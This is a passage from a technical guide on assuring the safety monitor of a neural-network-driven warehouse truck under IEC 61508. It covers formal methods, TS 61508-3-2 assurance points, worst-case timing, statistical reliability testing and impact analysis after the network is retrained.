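| Designing the software architecture | A.2 | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Detailed design | A.4 | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Module testing and integration | A.5 | None listed | Recommended | Recommended |
| Software verification, by formal proof | A.9 | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
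| Modelling for system safety validation | B.5 | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

Escher lists no ratings for SIL 1.

Neither rating forces a developer to use a technique. Omron's *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures From Those Recommended* (2025) explains that developers must select techniques appropriate to the SIL, which may include some that aren't in the tables. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique should give the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. Leaving out a technique that is only recommended doesn't require the assessor's agreement, but the developer must still document the chosen techniques, and some clauses require a justification even when a team follows every recommendation. This explanation was probably written for the first edition, so a team should check the details against the 2010 text.

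The truck's team could therefore build a SIL 2 monitor without formal methods and still conform. Raising the safety function to SIL 3 would change only the rating for module testing. An assessment template from The 61508 Association uses a similar scale. The assessor looks for a specification tool or a semi-formal method, such as a state machine of a defined type, at SIL 3. The assessor looks for a formal specification of the safety function only at SIL 4. At every SIL, the developer who reviews the requirements must be able to read any formal notation in them. A control engineer who writes the truck's requirements in temporal logic therefore needs at least one colleague who understands it.

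There are still good reasons to use formal methods at SIL 2. According to Escher Technologies, Part 3 lets a team reduce the scope of module testing if it uses suitable formal methods. The truck's monitor must miss no more than one rescue in 20,000, which would take a lot of testing to show. A proof about the monitor's program supports the low probability of imperfection that Littlewood and Rushby's calculation needs.

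### What the name leaves open

Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, criticises some technique names in the tables as too general and others as too specific. A reliability block diagram is one specific calculation, which derives a system's reliability from that of its parts if they fail independently. "Formal methods" covers hundreds of techniques for writing specifications, assessing designs and code, and deriving tests.

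In *The Use of Formal Methods*, Ladkin imagines several projects that might count as using formal methods. In one, an experienced engineer writes a system's requirements and design in formal logic, then uses a theorem prover to show that the design meets each requirement. Most people would accept this as a formal method, but they might hesitate if a summer intern had done the same work while learning the tool. Most of the leading software engineers Ladkin knows would not accept a design drawn in UML, a diagram notation that two engineers can read differently. It might count if a trusted code generator turned the diagram directly into C.

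Even the experienced engineer's proof does not rule out many problems. The code may not follow the design, the requirements may omit a dangerous situation, or someone may have changed the design after the proof. The compiler may also produce instructions that behave slightly differently from the source code. If the truck's compliance checklist contains only "formal methods: used", the assessor still has to ask what the team proved, and about which document or program.

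A broad label has one advantage over a list of named tools, which would have become outdated in the 16 years the 2010 edition has been in force. Ladkin proposes naming tasks instead.

### The Finsbury Group's 26 tasks

Ladkin drew up a list of such tasks and refined it with the Finsbury Group, an informal circle of software engineers that included Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and Martyn Thomas. They listed only tasks for which industry already had mature methods. John Rushby joined the discussion by email and pointed out that runtime verification was mature too. The list in *The Use of Formal Methods* groups naturally as follows:

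| Subject | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Write the functional requirements formally (1) and analyse them (2); do the same for the safety requirements (3, 4); prove properties such as consistency (5); model the requirements and check the model (6) |
| Design | Write a formal design specification (7); analyse it (8); prove that it fulfils the requirements (9); model it and check the model (10); analyse data flow and possible run-time errors (11) |
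| Source code | Develop code and design together (12); generate code automatically (13); prove that any intermediate specification fulfils the design (14); generate the conditions that a proof of the code must establish (15); give the source language a rigorous meaning (16); prove properties such as freedom from certain run-time errors (17); prove that the code fulfils the design (18) |
| Tests | Derive tests from the functional requirements (19), the safety requirements (20), the design (21), an intermediate specification (22) and the source code (23) |
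| Coding rules, timing and operation | Check the code against a coding standard such as MISRA C (24); analyse the worst-case execution time (25); synthesise monitors or verify the software at runtime (26) |

An assessor can ask about each task separately. Ladkin warns that ticking off the list doesn't assure quality, because a project needs to do the right tasks well and have evidence for each. Task 26 is the closest to the truck's arrangement, but it doesn't replace the other 25. The monitor is itself safety software, so someone has to check its requirements, code and timing.

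### Assurance points

In August 2024 IEC published TS 61508-3-2, a technical specification on the use of mathematical and logical techniques for software. According to its introduction, which appears in IEC's official sample, these techniques are what Part 3 means by "formal methods", and their uses include monitoring the correct operation of software at runtime. The introduction also warns that software developed according to the recommendations of the 2010 edition can still fail while running, for example by dividing by zero. Newer techniques can rule out many of these failures.

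The specification is built around the assurance point, which consists of two artefacts and a property that relates them:

(S₁, S₂, P), where P(S₁, S₂) can be mathematically proved

Each artefact can be software or a document. For the truck, S₁ could be the monitor's design, S₂ its source code, and P the property that the code commands braking whenever the design requires it. This answers Ladkin's criticism, because a claim in this form identifies both what the team has proved and what the proof is about. According to a note in the definition, some proofs are too complex to write out in full or for an assessor to check reliably. This is less of a problem for the truck's monitor because it is small.

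IEC requires an unambiguous, rigorous formal safety requirements specification for the software components. This specification can also serve as the software safety requirements specification that Part 3 already requires. The later clauses cover the design, the source language, compilation and run-time errors, in the same order as a set of proposals Ladkin made for the standard.

A claim of conformity to TS 61508-3-2 can cover less than a buyer expects. A developer has to satisfy only the clauses relevant to the parts of the lifecycle where it applies formal techniques, and has to justify that selection. A monitor could therefore conform whether its proofs extend from its requirements down to its machine instructions or leave out the compiler. A truck manufacturer buying a monitor should ask for the list of assurance points.

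The third edition of Part 3 will refer to TS 61508-3-2. According to IEC's summary of the final draft, the edition clarifies the requirements on formal methods in every phase of the software lifecycle. It also moves the analysis of how the software can fail from the final assessment to the architectural design, where changes are easier to make, and collects the traceability requirements for the whole lifecycle in a new table. Provers and compilers will fall under a new annex on offline support tools. The summary lists no new ratings, so teams should compare the published tables with those of 2010. They should also check whether the new edition makes TS 61508-3-2 binding, because a reference alone does not.

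### A chain of proof for the truck's monitor

To connect the hazard with the instructions that run on the truck, a team has to establish six links:

| Link | What the team has to show | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard to formal requirement | The formula excludes the collisions that matter | Judgement about the warehouse |
| Requirement to safe set | Braking at the boundary keeps the truck from hitting anything | Mathematical proof that relies on claims about physics |
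| Safe set to monitor logic | The logic brakes in every case in which the safe set requires it | Software proof |
| Logic to source code | The code computes what the logic prescribes | Software proof |
| Source code to object code | The machine instructions behave as the source code does | Software proof |
| Object code to timely execution | The program always finishes within its time limit | Software analysis that relies on a model of the processor |

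The standard's recommendations on formal methods in Part 3 concern software, so they apply most directly to the last four links.

### From the hazard to the safe set

The hazard analysis names the event, which is that the truck hits a pedestrian. A first formal requirement could be

□ (d > 0 or v = 0)

The requirement is that, at every moment, the truck either has some clear distance d ahead of it or is standing still. Without the second condition, a parked truck would violate the requirement if someone walked up and touched the front of it.

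IEC describes three ways a safety requirements specification can be inadequate, and this formula is vulnerable to all of them. It can miss a dangerous behaviour, such as the truck reversing into someone while the floor ahead is clear. It can be ambiguous, because in a bend "ahead" could mean straight in front of the truck or along its path. Its language can also be too limited to tell dangerous behaviour from harmless behaviour. The distance d does not distinguish a plastic strip curtain from a wall, so the truck would have to stop at a doorway it could safely drive through.

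Ladkin proposes checking requirements for relative completeness, which means that they exclude every dangerous behaviour their vocabulary can express. Speed can be negative, so this check would draw attention to reversing. The formula has no symbol for the height of the load, so the check would not reveal that a tall load can tip over, and analysts have to identify that hazard themselves.

The second link is the proof that the safe set is invariant. A theorem prover can check every step, and ModelPlex can derive runtime checks from the result. But the proof applies to the truck only while the earlier assumptions about braking, delay and stationary obstacles are true.

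The requirement and the switching condition are both documents, so a formal proof relating them could qualify as an assurance point. The premises about brakes, sensors and people concern physics and behaviour, so the team has to support them with measurements and the monitors for development assumptions. In its criteria for SIL 4, The 61508 Association also calls for independent validation of any use of control theory. Such validation is sensible for the truck at SIL 2 too, because no later proof would detect an error in the stopping formula.

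### From the safe set to monitor logic

RVS, Ladkin's research group in Bielefeld, points out in a paper that software can't be safe or unsafe by itself. Only the hardware it controls can act dangerously, so the software's requirements have to come from those for the whole system. The truck's program doesn't have the true distance d, only the scanner's reading m and the measured speed s. Its requirement could be to command braking within 20 milliseconds whenever m is no greater than the switching distance for s. This leaves the other 80 milliseconds of the permitted delay for the scanner and the brakes.

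The safe set uses real numbers, but a small embedded program may use only whole numbers. Suppose it stores distances in tenths of a millimetre and speeds in tenths of a millimetre per second. With the earlier figures for delay, acceleration and braking, it must brake when

m ≤ s/10 + 250 + (s + 5,000)²/100,000

At 6 m/s, s is 60,000 and the right-hand side is 48,500, which is the same 4.85 metres as before. Whole-number division drops the remainder, so the two divisions together can make the result almost 0.2 millimetres too short. The designers can add 2 to the result so that the proof succeeds. If the program stored distances in decimetres, the same rounding could make the result almost 20 centimetres too short. The scanner's measurement error needs a separate, larger margin.

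The rules for restarting the truck suit model checking, in which a program examines every state of a model to check whether a property holds. Here the program could check that the truck never leaves the mode "waiting for an operator" until someone acknowledges the stop. Four modes, an intervention count from 0 to 3, a floor that is clear or not, and a button that someone has pressed or not give 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 combinations. Counting two seconds of clear floor in 10-millisecond cycles multiplies the number by 200, to 12,800, which is still easy to check.

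The rule about three interventions within an hour is harder to check. An hour has 360,000 cycles, so storing the exact age of each intervention would multiply the number of states by 360,000 per intervention. Engineers can instead record only whether each one happened within the last hour. IEC notes that much of the power of model checking comes from such abstraction. The team must then show that the simpler model still includes everything the real program can do.

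### From logic to source code

A programmer could easily introduce an overflow when coding the formula above. A signed 32-bit variable can hold at most about 2.1 billion, but at 6 m/s the squared term reaches 65,000², or about 4.2 billion, before the division. On many processors the result wraps round to a negative number, and the program calculates a switching distance of 0.56 metres instead of 4.85. A truck whose network holds its speed would then hit the obstacle at almost 6 m/s.

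The overflow occurs only above 4.1 m/s. If the team ran its tests at up to 4 m/s to protect the test staff, every test would pass.

Abstract interpretation, a form of static analysis, finds this error without running the program. It calculates with ranges of values instead of single values. Given a speed between 0 and 60,000, it calculates that the square can reach 3.6 billion and warns that the variable is too small. IEC's definition requires the analysis to be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true. A sound analysis may still raise false alarms, which someone has to examine.

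Code that never overflows can still compute the wrong distance. To show that the result is right, developers can write a contract for each function that defines its permitted inputs and required result, and have a prover check the function against the contract for all permitted inputs. Escher's tool for C proves that both the calling code and the called code satisfy the contract. If a prover finds no proof, the code may still be correct, because most provers can't prove every true statement. Developers then have to supply intermediate steps for the proof or simplify the code.

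### From source code to object code

Under TS 61508-3-2, the team chooses an executable source code level, the level at which the code fully and exactly describes the software's behaviour. This choice matters when a tool translates state machine diagrams into C, because the team could treat either as the source. If the proofs are about the diagrams, the team also needs evidence that the translation into C is correct.

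The compiler can remove a safety check that looks sound in the source code. For example, a programmer worried about overflow might add a line that triggers braking if the squared term is negative. C leaves signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens and that a square is therefore never negative. It can then delete the line. A reviewer reading the source code would still see the check, even though the software running on the truck lacks it.

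This is one reason coding standards forbid undefined language features. For further assurance, the team could use a compiler with its own correctness proof, such as CompCert for C, or compare the monitor's object code with its source. The comparison is feasible because the program is short, but the team has to repeat it after changing the compiler or its settings.

### From object code to timely execution

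The monitor has 20 milliseconds to respond. A new scanner reading may wait almost 10 milliseconds for the next cycle, which leaves 10 for the program. Worst-case execution time analysis calculates a trustworthy upper bound on how long the program's instructions take on particular hardware. The longest measured time is not such a bound, even with as many samples as the 10,000 that Nesti and colleagues took on their pendulum.

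The execution time is how long the program takes if nothing interrupts it. The response time also includes interruptions and waiting. If the monitor needs at most 3 milliseconds to run, a more urgent task interrupts it for at most 2 milliseconds, and it waits at most 1 millisecond for a shared resource, then it responds within 6 milliseconds.

When the monitor and the network share a computer, the network can slow the monitor's memory access, and IEC counts this interference as part of the execution time. If it raises the execution time from 3 to 8 milliseconds, the response takes 11 milliseconds and misses the limit, even though the program's logic is unchanged. The analysis also depends on an accurate processor model, which is hard to obtain for multicore chips.

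Even a complete chain of proofs extends only to the braking command at the output of the monitor's computer. The relay, brakes and tyres must then stop the vehicle. Hardware failure rates and brake tests cover that part of the safety function, and a software proof cannot replace them.

### Are safety filters a formal method?

Hess and colleagues describe safety filters as "aligned with the use of formal methods encouraged in IEC 61508". They add that one can treat a filter itself as a formal verification and enforcement mechanism.

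Much of this is right. A safe set specifies exactly when the truck must brake, and the proof of invariance shows why braking then is enough. Both fit the purpose of the recommendation on formal specification.

But Hess and colleagues base the alignment on the fact that filters monitor and intervene. A safety filter is formal because of the proof behind it, and a component can monitor and intervene without one. Risknowlogy's sample monitor for a dosing pump, for example, does both with a few handwritten checks.

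That proof covers the second of the six links and helps with the first and third. The analysis by Hess and colleagues assumes that the system's state is measured perfectly, and it covers the control law rather than the program that implements it. A truck's filter with a flawless safe set and the overflow error would fit their description, but it would fail at full speed.

In IEC's definition of runtime verification, developers place monitoring variables in a program to show whether its computation is running correctly. The truck's monitor does not fit this definition either, because it checks the truck's position and speed regardless of what happens inside the network. A check inside the monitor that its calculated switching distance never decreases as speed rises would fit. It could reveal the overflow during operation, if the compiler did not remove the check.

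The manufacturer can therefore claim in the safety case that the stopping condition is formally specified and that invariance is proved under listed assumptions. Each step from that logic to code that runs on time needs a separate claim, and at SIL 2 the team can choose proof or testing for each one. Static analysis for run-time errors is a good place to start, because it is largely automated and the errors it finds can disable the monitor. Proving that the code matches the logic takes more effort but is realistic for a program this small. Timing analysis is hard to leave out on a shared computer, since tests may never produce the worst interference.

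### A synthesised controller for a collaborative robot

Engineers can have a tool construct a controller from the requirements instead of writing one and then verifying it. In *Verified synthesis of optimal safety controllers for human-robot collaboration* (2022), Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues did this for a work cell at a British company. An operator and a robot arm exchange workpieces across a shared workbench, and the arm carries each piece to a spot welder. A laser range finder monitors the area around the machines, and a light barrier detects anyone reaching across the bench.

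The safety analysis covered three accidents: a harsh collision with the arm, lighter contact with it, and burns from welding sparks. It also identified four situations that could lead to them. For each situation, the researchers wrote one requirement for removing the danger and another for resuming work:

| Situation | Response | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and robot use the workbench at the same time | The robot makes a suitable response, such as a monitored stop with its power still on | The operator has left the bench |
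| The operator reaches into the workbench while the robot is away | If the robot brings a workpiece to the bench, it limits its power and force | The operator has left the bench |
| The operator enters the guarded area while the machines are active | The welder switches off, the robot adapts its speed to the distance, and a signal asks the operator to leave | The operator has left the area |
| The operator is close to the active welder | The welder switches off and the robot stops | The operator has left and someone has reset the system |

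Gleirscher and colleagues modelled the cell as a Markov decision process, in which the controller chooses an action and chance then determines the next state with given probabilities. The model covered the operator, the machines and the controller. They used two tools, Prism and evoChecker, to search possible controllers for ones that met the correctness criteria and scored well on others, such as productivity and avoiding nuisance to the operator. They also verified safety properties of the model and the probability of reaching a desired state without passing through a dangerous one.

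These results depend on the model, which includes probabilities for operators' mistakes and sensor errors. Model checking can't verify those probabilities. If operators in the real cell reach across the bench more often than in the model, the accident probability may be too low even though it was calculated correctly.

The team then translated the controller into code for a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell. They checked the translation with randomised tests that reused the properties from model checking, but did not prove that the code matches the verified logic. Because pandemic restrictions limited access to the physical cell, they deployed and tested the controllers in the digital twin instead. There, the controller kept the process largely free of accidents and made it more productive by resuming work automatically after some hazards.

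For the truck, synthesis would be most useful for the restart rules, where several modes and conditions interact. The stopping condition is simple enough to write by hand. A manufacturer that used synthesis would still need evidence that the generated code follows the verified model, and records from real warehouses of how often people step in front of a truck that is about to restart.

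## Testing the monitored system and controlling later changes

A proof about the truck applies to a description of it, such as a braking model or a program, and the description may not match the machine. A proof may also contain a mistake, and a team that finds one still doesn't know whether the system fails almost never or very often. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, regard the mismatch as the more fundamental problem. Validation therefore tests the finished truck, with its real scanner, computer, brakes and tyres, against the safety requirements specification.

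### Tests on the finished truck

According to The 61508 Association, the validation plan should specify who tests what, where and when, and what counts as a pass. The pass criteria include the input signals with their sequence and values, the expected outputs, and limits such as timing. The plan needs test cases for every software safety requirement, in every operating mode and transition between modes. The team should agree the plan with the assessor.

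| Test | What the team does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Replaces the network with a program that commands full speed, repeats old messages or sends nothing | The truck stops before the obstacle |
| Forced switching | Drives at a foam dummy, commanding full acceleration until the monitor intervenes | The truck stops before the dummy, even with the heaviest load and worn tyres |
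| Reaction time | Measures the time from an obstacle's appearance to the start of braking, with the network at full computing load | At most 0.1 seconds |
| Sensor faults | Disconnects the scanner, covers its window, freezes its readings or adds an offset | The truck brakes, or the error stays within the margin allowed for it |
| False stops | Drives normal routes with clear floor ahead | No more stops per hour than the specification allows |
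| Recovery | Clears the obstacle, presses the restart button too early, or switches the power off and on | The truck restarts only under the specified conditions |

In the forced-switching test, the hardest state is the last one the monitor allows, just before the switching distance, with the network accelerating as hard as it can. At 6 m/s, the truck is then 4.85 metres from the dummy. A truck that exactly meets its assumptions stops right in front of the dummy. If braking starts after 0.12 seconds instead of 0.1, the truck needs 5.11 metres to stop and hits the dummy at about 1.6 m/s. The team should repeat the test at several speeds up to the maximum, because slower tests would not reveal an error like the overflow above 4.1 m/s.

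The distance left after each stop is worth recording along with the pass or fail result. A truck that usually stops 60 centimetres short, but only 5 centimetres short on worn tyres, passes every test, but the smaller distance gives its owner a reason to change the tyres sooner. Software rarely gives such a warning because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, it fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than when a measurable stress becomes too high.

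Reaction times need many measurements because they vary with when in the scanner's cycle an obstacle appears. Even if none of 300 measurements exceeded 0.1 seconds, they would show, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than one reaction in 100 takes longer than that.

For sensor faults, Ferreira and colleagues advise testing the monitor against every threat that the safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may detect some errors much better than others. The truck's monitor can easily detect a disconnected scanner, but a scanner that reads 20 centimetres too far shows no obvious sign of a fault. Without a margin for this error, the truck would hit the obstacle at 1.4 m/s.

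Recovery tests should include a loss of power. If the truck loses its record of recent interventions when it restarts, staff can bypass the limit of three an hour by switching it off and on.

### FAME: a monitor tested in simulation

The conclusions that test results can support depend on the number of trials and what they tested. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports a test of FAME, a method that turns safety requirements written in a temporal logic into monitor programs. Yang and Wang designed FAME for silent failures, in which a network gives a confident wrong answer without any error message.

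The test used a simulated car with a forward-facing camera and YOLOv4, a neural network for detecting objects. The monitor checked one property, that any object classified as a pedestrian within a 30-metre cone ahead of the car had a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of the frames it spent in the cone. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the processor time the network needed, and under 1 megabyte of memory.

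Yang and Wang ran 100 nominal scenarios with clear visibility and normal traffic. They designed another 100 to be hard, with rain, fog, glare from a low sun, and street furniture that partly hid pedestrians. The network violated the safety requirement 31 times in the hard scenarios, always silently. The monitor caught 29 of these violations and raised no false alarms in the nominal scenarios.

In one of the 29 cases, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the network's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, glare made the network miss a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor detected this miss because it had been tracking the pedestrian, and the detections stopped while the pedestrian was still in the cone. If the pedestrian had first come into view during the glare, there would have been no earlier track, and this check would not have caught the miss.

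The monitor missed both violations because the network had labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The property covered only objects that the network classified as pedestrians, so the monitor did not check the mislabelled pedestrians. Yang and Wang call this a specification gap rather than a monitor failure, but the danger to the pedestrian is the same either way.

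A new rule proposed to close the gap would forbid the network from ever labeling a true pedestrian as a statue. The rule can be checked in simulation because the program has a record of which objects are pedestrians. On the road, the monitor would need another source for this information, and a source good enough to check the rule could detect pedestrians without the network. The truck's monitor avoids the problem by braking for anything its own scanner detects.

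The 93.5% detection rate also depends partly on how the researchers defined failure. They counted a failure when the network's output broke the same property that the monitor evaluated. High agreement therefore shows that the monitor program does what its formula requires, but it is weaker evidence that the formula covers the dangerous situations. The researchers also counted warnings without testing whether the car could still have stopped after each one.

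### What two misses in 31 support

Two misses in 31 give an estimated miss rate of 6.5%. With so few cases, the true rate could be much higher. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the miss rate p at which a result this good or better would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)³¹ + 31p(1 − p)³⁰ + 465p²(1 − p)²⁹ = 0.05

Solving gives an upper bound of about 19%. The truck's safety function may miss at most one rescue in 20,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. The 6.5% estimate is about 1,300 times this allowance, and the upper bound is about 3,800 times. Even if FAME had caught all 31 violations, the upper bound would still have been about 9%, more than 1,800 times the allowance.

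Yang and Wang were not trying to show such a low rate, and they limit their findings to one simulated system, one type of property and one network. They also chose the hard scenarios to provoke failures, so 6.5% does not predict performance on any real road. A buyer who reads "93.5% detection" on a data sheet should still do this calculation.

The test results also don't rule out frequent false alarms. For zero alarms in 100 runs, Yang and Wang calculate a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 3.6%. If one scenario corresponds to one approach to an obstacle, and the truck makes 20 approaches an hour, a rate of 3.6% would mean a false stop about every 83 minutes.

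### Failure-free testing

To show a low miss rate p by testing alone, the team can use the same rule as for the earlier test periods. At 95% confidence, the number of demands without a single miss comes to

n ≈ 3/p = 3 / (5 × 10⁻⁵) = 60,000 demands

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same rule, with 4.6 in place of 3 for 99% confidence, which would require 92,000 demands. At one demand every 100 hours, the 60,000 demands needed for 95% confidence would take 6 million hours. One truck driving 5,000 hours a year would need 1,200 years, and a fleet of 100 would need 12 years.

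A single miss would raise the number of demands required for 95% confidence to about 95,000, provided the team left the software unchanged. If they corrected the fault, they would have a new program and would have to start counting again.

Butler and Finelli of NASA illustrated the general problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) with a system that has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour mission. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They considered statistical testing impractical for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The truck's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour is just above that, so testing is not hopeless but very expensive.

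Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different calculation. Someone who has no other evidence about a system and has watched it run for t₀ hours without failure should expect it to survive another t hours with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the fleet drives for a year, or 500,000 hours, without a failure, the chance of another such year is 50%. The chance would be 78% for a safety function that exactly met its limit. The observer needs strong evidence from another source to justify more confidence than the running time supports.

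Neither pair proposed a fixed numerical limit for all software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini object to later authors who cite them for such a limit, usually 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. The reliability a team can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget for testing.

IEC 61508 does not require a test of 60,000 demands. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that the standard gives a safety function a reliability target but does not require developers to demonstrate that its software meets the resulting target. They think such demonstrations should be routine, though they know of very few.

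### Staging the demands

Nearly all of the 6 million hours would pass without a demand. Butler and Finelli show that testing takes far less time for a system that rarely receives inputs in service, if testers can supply those inputs quickly. If the truck's team can stage a rescue every five minutes, 60,000 rescues take 5,000 hours. Ten trucks could finish in about three months of ordinary working days.

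The harder part is making the staged rescues count as evidence. Ladkin and Littlewood list the conditions, which include the following:

- The tests present the same distribution of inputs as later service. It has to be identical, not just similar.
- The result of one test does not depend on earlier tests.
- The probability of failure stays constant.
- The testers detect and record every failure.

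Hidden influences on software can be dangerous. In one example, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

For the truck, the first condition is the hardest to meet, because the network's mistakes determine which rescues occur and the team can't list those mistakes in advance. If staff stage 60,000 rescues with a foam dummy standing upright in the middle of an aisle, they have strong evidence only about that situation.

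The second condition is easier to meet for the stopping rule, which uses only the current distance and speed. The restart rule depends on how many interventions occurred in the last hour, so each test of that rule has to start from a known count.

Tests may also be correlated because they are similar. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses this problem with conservative statistics. Suppose the team makes 100 slight variations of each of 600 scenes. If all the variations of a scene pass or fail together, the 60,000 tests count as only 600 and support a miss rate of one in 200.

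### What simulation and proof can replace

Running 60,000 simulated rescues of 10 seconds each takes about a week on one computer, even in real time. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheaper computing had made such campaigns feasible. Confidence in the results then depends on the test harness, which feeds in the inputs, and the oracle, which decides whether each run passed. If the oracle uses the same wrong stopping formula as the monitor, it will pass every run.

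*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) recommends simulation for rare conditions and for crashes that would endanger people in real tests. Engineers can find the critical cases in simulation and repeat only those on the physical system. But they also have to show that the simulated data match real data, and it is not enough that an image looks realistic to a person. For example, the truck's simulated scanner may return a distance for every surface, while the real one receives almost no reflection from black trousers.

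| Question about the truck | Proof | Simulation | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the program compute the right distance at every speed? | Covers every speed | Covers a sample | Covers a small sample |
| Does the truck stop in many layouts and traffic situations? | Covers those that fit the model | Covers many, if the models of truck and sensors are accurate | Covers a few |
| How hard do the brakes work with worn tyres? | Takes the value as an assumption | Takes the value as an input | Measures it |
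| Does the scanner detect dark clothing? | Takes detection as an assumption | Needs measured reflection data | Measures it |
| Which dangerous situations will the network create? | Gives no answer | Finds some of them | Finds some, mainly in long trials |

A sensible plan uses proof for the program, simulation for the variety of scenes, and physical tests for the brakes, the scanner and the total delay. It also compares a sample of simulated stops with real ones. If the simulated truck consistently stops 30 centimetres earlier than the real one, the team has to correct the simulation before relying on its other results.

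Combining these results into one failure probability is still difficult. Bayesian methods update an assessor's initial belief with test results. A proof could justify a strong initial belief, but the answer then depends on how strong that belief is. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reduces this dependence by considering a collection of such calculations and using the most pessimistic prediction of failure-free operation. The assessor must still justify which initial beliefs to include. Data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false would help, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects it.

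### What retraining changes

If the developer retrains the truck's network to drive more smoothly, the proof of the monitor's program remains valid, but the monitor's environment changes, because the network is part of it. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a reliability measured in one environment does not carry over to another.

Suppose the monitor cannot detect loads that stick out from a rack above the scanning plane, and that these loads cause one in 40,000 of the situations in which the old network needs rescuing. At one rescue in 100 hours, the monitor misses 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ rescues per hour. Retraining then removes nine tenths of the other situations but none of those caused by overhanging loads. The network now needs rescuing only about once in 1,000 hours, but the monitor misses about one rescue in 4,000, so the hourly rate of misses is still 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. A team that multiplied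 the new demand rate by the old miss rate would get 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ and wrongly conclude that the truck had become ten times safer.

| Part of the safety case | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Proof of the monitor's program | Remains valid if the program, compiler settings and processor are unchanged |
| Brake and scanner tests | Remain valid unless the truck now uses other floors, loads or routes |
| Timing on a shared computer | Needs a new analysis, because a larger network may slow the monitor |
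| Demand rate | Needs a new measurement |
| Miss rate | Needs a new estimate, because the mix of situations has changed |
| Other hazards, such as tipping or losing the load | Need a check against the new pattern of speed commands |

Recordings from the old network are of limited use for these checks. If the new network would have turned left where the old one went straight, the recording doesn't show what it would have seen next. So these checks require the new network to drive, first in simulation and then on a few trucks.

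To test the demand rate, the developer could run five trucks for a total of 1,000 hours, which takes about two weeks. At the permitted rate of one rescue in 100 hours, the expected number of rescues is 10, and four or fewer would show at 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit. A network that needed rescuing only half as often as permitted would fail this test more than half the time, so the developer may prefer a longer trial. The count should include times when the network needed rescuing but the monitor missed it.

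### The modification procedure

IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis before a modification. In *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues quote the standard's definition, which covers the effects of a change on other parts of the same system and on other systems. They add that the standard gives no guidance on how to do the analysis, which leaves newcomers "totally in the dark".

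The safer reading is that every retraining may change the safety analysis, although a manufacturer might argue that retraining needs no impact analysis because the network is not safety-related software. The safety requirements contain a demand rate that comes from the network, and the definition of impact analysis includes effects on other systems.

The steps that Myklebust and colleagues recommend, together with The 61508 Association's checks on configuration management, give a workable procedure for the truck:

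1. Record the request, the reason for it, and the exact versions of the network and its training data.
2. Trace which requirements, tests and earlier analyses depend on the network's behaviour.
3. Assess the risk of making the change and the risk of leaving things as they are.
4. Decide which tests to repeat, and carry them out.
5. Have the change approved, with a reference to the impact analysis.
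6. Check that the new version has completely replaced the old one on every truck, and keep the means to rebuild the old version.

According to ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?*, a competent person or team in a process plant writes the impact assessment for a change, and an independent person or team reviews it. Work would then return to the hazard and risk analysis if a retrained network had a higher demand rate, or to software development if the change were a new compiler version.

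The traces in step 2 must already exist. Without them, Myklebust and colleagues expect the analysis to be extremely difficult and costly. They also know of inadequate reports that delayed products by months or even years.

A change to the monitor itself needs much more caution. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad correction can do unbounded harm, because it can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. Statistical evidence gathered before the correction then counts for little, even if only one line changed. Proof has an advantage here because the team can often rerun the prover on the changed program within hours.

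### Signs that the analysis has expired

The warehouse can change even if nobody modifies the truck. Process Online's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* describes a process plant whose safety system had not changed since installation and whose devices underwent regular proof tests. When analysts replaced the assumed demand rate with the real one, the required level rose from SIL 1 to SIL 3, which proof tests could not have revealed.

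The truck's operator can watch for such changes in the records from normal service:

| Record | Sign that the analysis has expired | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Rescues per hour | A rate above one in 100 hours that chance does not explain | Demand rate and permitted miss rate |
| Time near the boundary | A lasting rise after a change of layout, staff or software | The situations covered by the hazard analysis |
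| Assumption alarms | An inspection confirms weak braking or a late response | Switching distance |
| Near misses without an intervention | A single confirmed case | Scanner coverage and the monitor's condition |

A single site has few rescues, so a bad week may be due to chance. Five trucks should need about five rescues a week. Ten or more would happen by chance about once in 40 weeks, so ten is a reasonable threshold for an investigation. But even if the true rate doubled, only about half the weeks would reach that threshold. Pooling data from several sites gives a faster answer but can hide a problem at one of them.

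The monitor can provide more data by recording how long the truck spends within, say, half a metre of its switching distance. If this rises from two to ten seconds an hour after the operator moves the racks, the network is leaving smaller margins, and the operator can find out why before the number of rescues rises. Because this measurement and the monitor both use the scanner, they miss the same things, so staff need an easy way to report near misses.

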